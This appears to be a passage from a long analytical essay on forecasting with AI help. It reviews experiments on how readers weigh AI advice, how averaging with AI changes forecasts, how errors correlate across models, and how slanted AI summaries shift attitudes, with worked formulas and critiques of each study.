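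An invented example shows how much luck is involved. Suppose a share trades at $100 and typically moves $10 up or down in a month, and people's first forecasts are right on average. Raising those forecasts by $5.11 for no good reason will make them worse in the long run. But in any single month, the price has about a 40% chance of ending closer to the raised forecast than to the original one. Recruiting another 300 executives wouldn't reduce this chance, because their forecasts would all be judged against the same price.

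The experiment is much better evidence that ChatGPT changed what people expected. Many experienced people moved in the same direction after consulting a model that, according to Çelebi, had no live market data. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extended Nvidia's past rise into the future, that its detailed answers impressed people, and that it lacked the wariness a person feels when looking at a steeply rising chart. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiment did not test them separately, and it did not test the advice based on them, to consult an AI first and then discuss its answer with colleagues.

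### Thirty questions and three ways of using AI

A newer experiment, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), used many more outcomes. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put 78 of them into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other fourteen each had one of four language models (two small open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro). Each team discussed ten questions from a pool of 30 on the prediction market Polymarket, and each member then gave their own probabilities.

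Ming afterwards sorted the people who had used AI into three groups by how they had worked with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so forecasting 50% on every question would score 25.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
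| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of the four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

At face value, the results show that how people used the AI made a large difference. Those who reasoned with it did better than any of the four models did alone, while those who used it to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Ming writes that the best group "matched or exceeded" the market, but its score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

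These differences can't show that one way of using AI causes better forecasts, because people chose how to use it. Those who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives. They may already have been better forecasters, especially since the same traits were associated with better forecasts among people who had no AI. Telling everyone to reason with the AI might therefore improve forecasts little.

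The effective sample is also smaller than the number of people. Nine people could come from as few as three teams, and team members discussed the same questions and shared a model. Their scores therefore aren't independent, but the analysis treats them as if they were.

Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who did not avoids the need to sort people afterwards. Weighting the three groups by size gives an average of about 13.6 with AI and 14.7 without. That is an improvement of 0.011 on the ordinary Brier scale, but the AI users' scores varied so widely that chance could easily have produced it. Ming reports assigning the teams to the two conditions but doesn't say that the assignment was random.

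The people who supposedly copied the AI scored 10.4, which is hard to explain. Copying should have given them about 5.5, or at worst 7.1, the weakest model's score. Careless copying could explain the difference only if their forecasts were typically about 22 points away from the AI's. Either they weren't copying, or the models gave worse answers in conversation than when Ming tested them alone.

The scores of the people without AI are also oddly similar. Ming's confidence interval for their average, 14.4 to 15.0, implies that individual scores typically varied by only about one point, although each person answered just ten questions and different teams had different questions. A forecast of 80% scores 4 if the event happens and 64 if it doesn't, so one question can change a ten-question average by six points. Ming also excluded a participant whose score was −0.005, but an average of squares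 can't be negative. The scoring should be rechecked before anyone relies on these results.

The questions were easy for the market. A well-calibrated forecaster would have to be about 96% sure on every question to expect a score of 3.5. The market in Chai and colleagues' test of AI agents scored 13.4 on the same scale. A participant who copied the Polymarket price would have done about as well as the best group, and the paper mentions no rule against this. The study also didn't fix when people answered relative to when the market price was recorded. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger replication that will fix the timing and, where possible, assign people to different ways of using AI.

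A side experiment in the same study is relevant to digests that give evidence without a forecast. Another 30 people worked with a small model adjusted to ask questions and withhold answers. Nine of them reasoned with it in the way previously associated with good scores, and they scored 4.2. People who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Users disliked the model, rating it one or two out of ten. If this result holds, leaving out the AI's forecast would help few readers and remove the benefit for those who would have copied it.

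### When averaging people and AI helps

Readers don't have to decide for themselves how much to trust an AI. A website could ask for their forecast and average it with the AI's. An equal average is the same as moving halfway to the AI's forecast, but other weights are possible. Suppose the weaker forecaster has Brier score *A*, the stronger has Brier score *B*, and *G* is the average squared gap between their forecasts. If the weaker forecast gets weight *w*, the score of the mixture is

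w × A + (1 − w) × B − w(1 − w) × G

An equal average beats the stronger forecaster only if the difference in their scores, A − B, is less than half of *G*. A small weight on the weaker forecast can still help if the difference is less than *G*. If the difference is larger than that, any weight on the weaker forecast makes the result worse. For example, if the two forecasts are typically 20 points apart, *G* is 0.04, so an equal average beats the stronger forecaster only if the weaker one's score is less than 0.02 worse.

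*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an earlier study that Schoenegger also led, is the usual example of averaging that works. GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The researchers then showed each model the human crowd's median forecast and let it revise its answer. Separately, they averaged each model's first forecast with the human median.

| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
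|---|---|---|
| The model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| The model's revised forecast | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of first forecast and crowd | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The simple average was significantly better than the models' own revisions, even though the models had been warned against both ignoring the crowd and relying on it too much. But the study doesn't report the score of the crowd forecasts that the models saw, so it shows only that people can improve an AI's forecasts. By the formula above, averaging the crowd's forecasts with GPT-4's beat the crowd alone only if the two typically disagreed by more than 28 points, or 40 points for Claude 2. Typical disagreements that large seem unlikely, at least for Claude 2, so the crowd may have done just as well without AI.

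Two tests that used market prices in place of human forecasts illustrate the formula. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports a score of 0.219 for the average forecast of four AI models and 0.176 for the market (lower is better). An equal mixture scored 0.189, and a mixture with only 20% weight on the models scored 0.179. These scores imply that the models and the market typically disagreed by about 18 points, which makes *G* about 0.034. The market's score was better by 0.043, which is more than *G*, so no weight on the models could have improved on the market price.

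*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a different result for a specialized AI system. On one set of prediction markets, the market price was more accurate than the AI, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, was more accurate than either. On the market questions in ForecastBench, the AI was more accurate than the market price, and averaging in the price made the forecasts slightly worse (a score of 0.079 instead of 0.075, where lower is better). A less accurate forecast can still improve a more accurate one if it contains different information, but a publisher needs a record of past forecasts to know how much weight to give it.

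Averaging looked less promising in a contest about business ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well AI models and people predicted which of 30 technology projects then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. Each predicted ranking was scored by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best of three investors with MBA training scored 0.45, and the combined judgments of 346 managers scored 0.19. Averaging the rankings of Gemini and the best investor gave 0.67, which was lower than Gemini's score alone.

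Csaszar and colleagues conclude that combining people with AI brought no gain, and warn of an "augmentation trap" in which human judgment makes a superior machine worse. The combination's accuracy was 0.67, below Gemini's 0.74 but above the investors' 0.45. With only 30 projects, the shortfall against Gemini is too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody could have known in advance that Gemini would be the best of about 20 models, whereas an investor can decide in advance to take an average. Neither the investors nor the managers saw the AI's rankings, so the contest doesn't show what people would have done with them.

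In another design, people and software agents trade in the same market, so the price combines their views. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, used such markets to predict whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. They had trained the agents on 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets did at least as well as agent-only markets in four of six academic fields, but worse in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so the differences between fields may mean little.

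### Why shared mistakes limit the gain

Averaging works by letting errors cancel out, which can't happen if people and AI make the same errors. A reader and an AI that have read the same mistaken report will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Their forecasts will also be close together, which makes *G* small.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who has to decide how far to rely on an AI without knowing how good it is. If the person knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, they could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, they may want a rule that is sure never to make them worse. In Byun and Wilder's basic model, such a rule exists if the person's errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions and the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth. If the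 errors tend to go in the same direction, it exists only when

γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. For a poor forecaster, *n* is large, so relying on the AI can be safe even if the two share many errors. For an expert, *n* is close to zero, so even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes as the AI removes the guarantee.

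Byun and Wilder then found that people and AI tended to err in the same direction in real forecasting and social-science data. Telling the AI to concentrate on what people might have missed reduced this tendency but did not consistently remove it. Experts may still benefit from AI, but they need a record of its accuracy before they can be confident that they will.

### Why the results differ

A person using AI can forecast better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. In Ming's pilot, people who adopted the AI's answer scored 10.4, compared with 14.7 for people without AI and 5.5 for the models alone (lower is better). Writers could report this as a success or a failure, depending on whether they compare it with people alone or AI alone.

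Reviews of research on people working with AI often use the tougher standard of *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Byun and Wilder cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for the conclusion that studies typically fail to find it. AI can still help people without meeting this standard. Complementarity matters to someone deciding whether to ask people for forecasts at all. For a digest, the more relevant comparison is with what its readers would have believed without it, since most of them would not otherwise have looked up an AI's forecast.

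Studies also differ in which people they compare AI with. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* found that twelve AI models together were about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters, with Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.19. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a similar group of models did worse than a prediction market, with about twice its Brier score. It argues that the two results don't conflict, because matching people who each give a forecast is easier than matching traders who specialize in a subject, bet money and keep reacting to news and to each other.

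The studies also differ in how much the AI could add to what people already knew. Many of Schoenegger and colleagues' participants had little idea how large the Bitcoin hash rate or the number of flights should be, so even a biased assistant could correct their worst errors. The executives had already seen Nvidia's price chart, and a chatbot without live data could add little except its opinion. A digest seems most likely to help readers who haven't followed a subject, on questions where recent facts matter.

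Even good information may not improve a forecast. Csaszar and colleagues mention an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which language models changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. People also tend to move their forecasts only part of the way toward the advice they get, as the 69 forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) did, so they get only part of the benefit of good advice.

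The age of the AI also matters, because it affects whether the person or the AI is the weaker forecaster. Schoenegger and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4 forecast significantly worse than the median of a human crowd. The best systems have since matched superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Schoenegger and colleagues had anticipated such a change and compared it with chess, where people were stronger than computers until about 1994, could improve on computers' play for about a decade, and then fell far behind. If forecasting follows the same course, AI will help ordinary readers more than it did in 2023, but readers who adjust its forecasts will more often make them worse.

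## How strongly do readers anchor on an AI's number, and what if they all read the same one?

Suppose a reader thinks a rate cut is 30% likely, sees in a digest that an AI puts it at 60%, and settles on 45%. The reader has covered 15 of the 30 points between the two estimates, so the *weight on advice* is 0.5:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is the change in a reader's estimate divided by the gap between the AI's number and the reader's first estimate. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the reader copied it. The weight is negative if the reader moves away from the AI's number. For example, a reader who starts at 30%, sees 60% from the AI, and goes down to 27% has a weight of −0.1. The measure is erratic when the AI's number is close to the first estimate. If the AI says 32% and the reader rounds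 30% up to 35%, the weight is 2.5.

*Anchoring*, a narrower idea, means ending up closer to a number merely because one has seen it, even if it is irrelevant. An AI's forecast is usually relevant, so a weight of 0.5 could reflect anchoring, sensible learning or both. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of anchoring, but the experts also became more accurate overall, as one would expect of people using good information. To isolate anchoring, a researcher would have to show some people a number they know is random and measure how far their estimates still move toward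 it.

### How far people move

People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the advice. The true average may be lower, because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero, and some studies that found low weights appear to have gone unpublished.

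People gave advice more weight when they expected it to be good. The weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The actual accuracy of the advice had no clear effect, although only about a third of the results included enough information to check. Most questions about the news concern uncertain matters. With a neutral description, people gave advice a weight of 0.55 on uncertain matters such as share prices, and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities.

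Comparisons of AI and human advisers have produced conflicting results. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) had 87 students in Osaka estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then showed them an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* describes an experiment called the City Manager Game, in which 69 students forecast figures such as the number of applications for a city grant. The researchers wrote all the advice in advance and attributed it to the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

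| Experiment | Weight on AI | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Hanaki | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| City Manager Game, averaging each person's weight | 0.38 (city's AI), 0.41 (assistant) | 0.44 |
| City Manager Game, fitting one weight to all answers | 0.65 (city's AI), 0.55 (assistant) | 0.55 |

The two rows for the City Manager Game use the same answers, yet the city's AI comes last in one and first in the other. The fitted weight gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first estimate, so people probably moved a larger share of the way toward the advice in those rounds. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews other studies and reports that they have often found the opposite, with people tending to discount advice far from their own view. Fu and Hanaki's results may reconcile the two findings, because their students were more likely to respond to the advice at all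 when the gap was larger, but those who responded moved a smaller share of the way.

Labeling advice as AI-made may do little to change how much weight people give it. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave 118 students advice from a GPT model on multiple-choice questions and told some of them that it came from a human expert. Neither the label nor the correctness of the advice significantly affected how much weight the students gave it. Stated trust is also a poor guide to influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but they made similar donations whether they had received AI advice, human advice or none.

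An AI that argues for a choice can strongly influence people in either direction. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade had less effect.

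Time pressure raised the AI's influence on the pathologists, while experience lowered it. In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one from the AI. Readers who choose a digest because it is quick and know little about the subject are likely to rely on its numbers more than those experts did.

### Judging an AI by its last eight predictions

Readers of a daily digest will see some of its predictions succeed and others fail. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) used an experiment to study how people respond to such a record. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 rows of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided for each row whether to count on the ninth attempt succeeding. Everyone saw the same rows, but one group believed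 the rows recorded an AI's predictions of whether share prices would rise or fall, another a person's predictions, and a third rolls of a die.

The main measure is how much more often participants expected success after a mostly successful sequence than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 0.61 for human forecasters, 0.56 for AI and 0.30 for dice. The gap between human forecasters and AI was not statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it was in a regression that used every answer separately. After a recent run of successes, participants also tended to expect a failure from dice, but much less so from human forecasters or AI.

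Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human." They chose not to assess whether the reactions were correct, but we can roughly check this from the instructions. Participants knew that each row of dice rolls used a fixed, hidden target, so a row with many successes suggested an easy target. If all six possible targets were equally likely, the ninth roll would have about a 70% chance of success after six successes in eight rolls, and about a 30% chance after two. The dice group should therefore have reacted as strongly as possible, with a difference of 1, but it reacted the least.

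Eight predictions about share prices provide much less information. If half of all forecasters are right 50% of the time and the other half 55%, a forecaster who gets six of eight right has only about a 53% chance of getting the next one right. The experiment can't establish that people overreacted to the AI's record, because they could only choose whether to count on its next prediction being right, and a 53% chance is enough to justify doing so. But readers who would draw a confident conclusion from eight predictions could raise or lower their trust in a digest every week for no good reason.

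### How much weight the AI deserves

A reader who knows less than the AI should move most of the way toward its estimate, so a high weight on advice is not in itself an error. The best weight depends on how large the reader's and the AI's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

Let *r* be the typical size of the reader's error and *a* the typical size of the AI's. (Precisely, these are standard deviations of the distance from the true chance.) Assume that both are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. A reader who gives the AI weight *w* ends up with (1 − w) times their own error plus *w* times the AI's. The average square of that sum is

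(1 − w)²r² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)ρra

This is smallest where its slope is zero, at

best w = (r² − ρra) / (r² + a² − 2ρra)

Suppose the reader's typical error is 0.30 and the AI's is 0.20. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the AI's number is 0.09/0.13, or 0.69. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 0.06/0.07, or 0.86, because the reader's estimate adds less information to the AI's. At a correlation of two thirds, the best weight reaches 1, and the reader does best to copy the AI's number.

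| Weight on the AI | Squared error, independent errors | Squared error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.39 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| 0.69 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| 0.86 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

When errors are correlated, a reader who copies the AI's number does almost as well as one who uses the perfect weight, and much better than one who uses the typical weight of 0.39. This may partly explain why the people who copied in Ming's pilot beat those without AI.

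Bailey and colleagues describe a weight of 0.5 as rational. By the formula, that is right only when the reader and the adviser are equally accurate, whatever the correlation. They were nearly so in the Osaka experiment. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the students' first answers averaged 0.71, and the advice from ChatGPT and from other students each averaged 0.72. So the weight of 0.59 on ChatGPT was slightly too high, and the weight of 0.33 on other students was clearly too low. Accuracy rose by about 0.03 with ChatGPT's advice and half as much with the students'. Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger gain to better advice, but the advice was so similar in quality that the heavier weight seems a likelier reason.

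Nobody observes the true chance of an event, so a researcher can't measure *r*, *a* and ρ directly. But the earlier formula for averaging two forecasts gives the best weight from their Brier scores. With *A* as the score of the readers' first forecasts, *B* as the AI's and *G* as the average squared gap, it is

best w = 1/2 + (A − B) / 2G

The formula gives 1.125 for the invented trial in which readers' initial forecasts scored 0.220, the AI's scored 0.170, and the two typically differed by 20 points. A result above 1 means that no mixture of the two forecasts would have scored better than copying the AI's.

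A reader who uses a weight w other than the best one on every question loses G × (w − best w)². With independent errors, G is 0.13 in the example above, so a reader at 0.39 loses 0.13 × 0.30², or about 0.012. The loss is therefore very small for small mistakes in the weight, but it grows with the square of the mistake.

### Trusting too much, or trusting at the wrong time

Many studies of reliance define over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a right one, without working out the best weight to give the advice. Even these terms aren't used consistently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three classifications of a person who starts out wrong, gets correct advice from an AI and follows it. The label is "appropriate reliance" in one and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

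Both labels also depend on single outcomes, so someone who sensibly follows an AI that is right 80% of the time will appear to over-rely on it one time in five.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal chooser, who sees both the person's answer and the AI's and picks the one more likely to be right, given everything visible about the question. A person's *reliance level* is how often they side with the AI when its answer differs from their own. People can fall short of the ideal by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, or by siding with it on the wrong questions.

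In an invented example, a reader and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI has an 80% chance of being right on each of the 60 questions about economic data, and the reader has a 70% chance on each of the 40 about local politics.

| Strategy | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always follow the reader | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
| Follow the AI on economics only | 76 |
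| Follow the AI 70 times, choosing the questions as well as possible | 72 |
| What the reader achieves while following the AI 70 times | 62 |

The ideal chooser follows the AI 60 times. By following it 70 times, the reader loses at least four right answers (76 − 72), which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The reader loses the other ten (72 − 62) by not recognizing which questions suited the AI. They call this *discrimination loss*, though it isn't the discrimination measured by the Brier score. To make experiments comparable, they divide both losses by 16, the number of right answers the ideal chooser gains over always following the AI.

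The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more than was ideal, but that this cost them very little. They lost far more by following it on the wrong questions. A general warning not to trust the AI would hardly have helped them. (The ideal chooser is hard to estimate, because every question is different and one can always find a rule that fits past answers perfectly. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a cruder chooser that sees only broad groups of questions.)

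The same problem arises when people blend a forecast with their own instead of choosing one. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* warns that an average weight can hide a mixture of people who ignore advice, people who average and people who adopt it. If everyone in the example with independent errors gives the AI a weight of 0.3, their average squared error is 0.048. If instead 30% copy the AI and 70% ignore it, the average weight is still 0.3, but the error is 0.075. A trial should therefore report the spread of the weights as well as their average.

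### When everyone reads the same number

When a forecasting website averages many people's forecasts, the correlation between their errors determines how much of the error cancels out. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

For 100 forecasters with a correlation of 0.2, the share is 0.208, so averaging removes about 79% of the error variance. At a correlation of 0.6, it removes only 40%. Dividing 1 by the share gives the effective number of independent forecasters, an idea that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to work on survey samples in 1965. The 100 people are equivalent to about 4.8 independent forecasters in the first case and 1.7 in the second, and adding a million more people would hardly change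 either figure.

A digest that gives everyone the same AI forecast can make each reader more accurate but the average of their forecasts less accurate. For example, suppose 100 readers have typical errors of 0.30 that correlate at 0.2, and all of them see the same AI forecast, which has a typical error of 0.20 that is independent of theirs.

| Weight on the AI | One reader's squared error | Squared error of the readers' average | Correlation between readers' errors |
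|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.20 |
| 0.32 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.27 |
| 0.69 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1 |

If readers all give the AI's number the weight that is best for each of them individually, 0.69, the crowd's average becomes slightly less accurate than if nobody had seen the AI. The best weight for the crowd is 0.32. People tend to stay close to their own opinions, which makes them less accurate individually but would work rather well for this crowd. The conflict matters little if readers only want good forecasts for themselves, but it matters more if somebody uses their average or if they trade in a market whose price the next day's digest will quote.

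In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had discussed a dilemma with a language model wrote advice that resembled their own model's messages, but the researchers detected no convergence among users of the same company's model. However, those people had separate conversations, while readers of a digest all see the same text and the same number.

### Do different AIs make different mistakes?

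Readers of rival digests would be more independent if the AI systems behind those digests made different errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors (forecast minus the outcome, coded 1 or 0) correlated at 0.77 on average. By the formula above, three such models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

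Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro defined an error. If an event with a 20% chance happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction without having made a mistake. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the models averaged about 0.175. If all of the crowd's score came from unforeseeable chance, that alone would make the errors of two such models correlate at nearly 0.5, even if their mistakes of judgment were unrelated. Removing this effect would leave a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between the mistakes themselves. That is still high, but Spiro's comparison with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, which come from other research, probably exaggerates the difference.

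Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, and when the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. But the results give no reason to expect newer and better models to make more independent errors.

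Spiro also tested whether AI had already influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move toward the models', but people and models may both have been moving toward the truth. After allowing for the eventual outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts, which is not distinguishable from zero. The true figure could plausibly be as high as 7%. If it were 2.3%, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro estimates that a good test would need about 500 questions.

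Another weakness is that the study measured the crowd's new position from February 2023 but took the AI's forecasts from models released later, which people forecasting in early 2023 could not have consulted. The absence of a detectable effect is therefore weak evidence about digest readers now, especially as Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and the site's median barely moves if only a few of them copy an AI.

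Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of events on largely the same subjects as AI models later did. For technology, both were about 25 points too high. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing. If so, an AI would often confirm a reader's mistake instead of correcting it. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because the comparison covers only five subjects and the pattern disappeared in later questions.

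### What might reduce the problem

A publisher could show forecasts from several models, but readers might treat their agreement as independent confirmation, a form of correlation neglect. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that people given several opinions rarely beat a simple average and can feel pressure to follow the majority. The publisher could also have the models confer before they forecast. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of one model.

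People seem to anchor less on a number when they see it after the background information. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), about 290 people estimated quantities after seeing both background information and an anchor. Their answers were about 51% as far from the anchor as the truth was when the anchor came first, and 68% as far when it came second. A digest could therefore print the evidence above the AI's forecast.

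A digest could also hide the forecast until readers ask for it. In the City Manager Game, students sometimes had to type a code to see the personal assistant's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Hiding the forecast would keep many readers' judgments independent, but those readers would miss advice that might have helped.

Publishing the AI's track record may do more for accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Telling people how accurate the AI was did more to help them recognize when to follow it than highlighting the words behind its verdict. A digest could go further and print a separate record for each subject, so readers know where the AI is reliable.

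The best-known remedy is to have people record their own estimate before they see the AI's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which this made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But in its own experiment, recording an estimate first had no such benefit when the AI explained why its answer was better than the person's. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which physicians did best when AI advice came after their own diagnosis, and worst without AI. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's estimate were about as accurate as those who saw it immediately.

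These mixed results make sense if recording an estimate first mainly leads people to give advice less weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* points out that people also anchor on their own first estimate, which can stop them from moving far enough toward good advice. Recording an estimate would then help readers who trust a poor AI too much, but harm those who already give a good one too little weight.

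Recording readers' first estimates more clearly benefits the crowd's forecast, because the AI can't have influenced those estimates. A publisher can average them and then add the AI's forecast once, at the weight that suits the average. In the example with 100 readers, the combined forecast would have a squared error of 0.013. Each reader could still give the AI a weight of 0.69 and reduce their own squared error to 0.028.

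## Do AI summaries leave readers with truer beliefs or with the summary's slant?

A digest that prints no probabilities can still change what its readers expect through its choice of facts, order and wording. Experiments have found that people remember more facts after reading an AI summary than after reading a human-written text, and that their opinions move toward the summary's slant. Most of these experiments asked about opinions or settled facts, so they don't directly show how summaries affect forecasts.

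### Two summaries of the same search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) is a clean test of framing. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed, in random order, four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. One group saw only these results. Everyone else's page also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasize either the benefits or the harms. The summaries added no information beyond what was in the results.

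Participants then rated, on six-point scales, their attitude to the product or practice (from bad to good, for example), their own intentions, and their support for a policy on it. The table shows how far the average answer moved toward the summary's side, compared with the group that saw no summary. Figures in parentheses give the same shift in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
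|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intentions | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Policy support | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.34 (0.23) |

These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, and chance could explain the benefit summaries' effects on intentions and policy support. Summaries of harms seem to have had larger effects, but that difference could also be due to chance.

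No later event will settle whether drinking raw milk is "foolish" or "wise," so although the experiment shows a shift in opinion, it can't show that any particular reader became mistaken. But the two groups had the same twelve results and ended up 0.77 points apart in attitude, so they can't both have given the evidence its proper weight.

A little algebra shows what this would cost if the ratings were probabilities. Suppose readers start at *p*, and half of them get a slant that moves them up by *d* while the other half get the opposite slant and move down by *d*. Whatever the true chance *t* is, the average squared error becomes

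½(p + d − t)² + ½(p − d − t)² = (p − t)² + d²

Opposite shifts of size d raise the average error by d², so if one group becomes more accurate, the other must lose more accuracy than the first gains. A shift of 0.4 points on a six-point scale is 8% of the distance between its ends. Opposite shifts of eight percentage points would raise the average expected Brier score by 0.0064, about a quarter of the 0.026 improvement that the reader in our rate-cut example can expect from moving from 30% to 46% on weak jobs data.

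### Placement, and influence that readers don't notice

Xu, Dash and colleagues also varied whether the summary appeared above all the results or halfway down. Putting it at the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, although only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. The shifts in the table average the two positions, which implies that a summary moved attitudes by about 0.5 points at the top and still moved them by about 0.3 halfway down.

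Benefit summaries had more influence on people who rated themselves less familiar with the topic. But people gave those ratings after seeing the page, which may have changed how familiar they felt. The mock results also weren't clickable, so nobody could check a summary against a full article.

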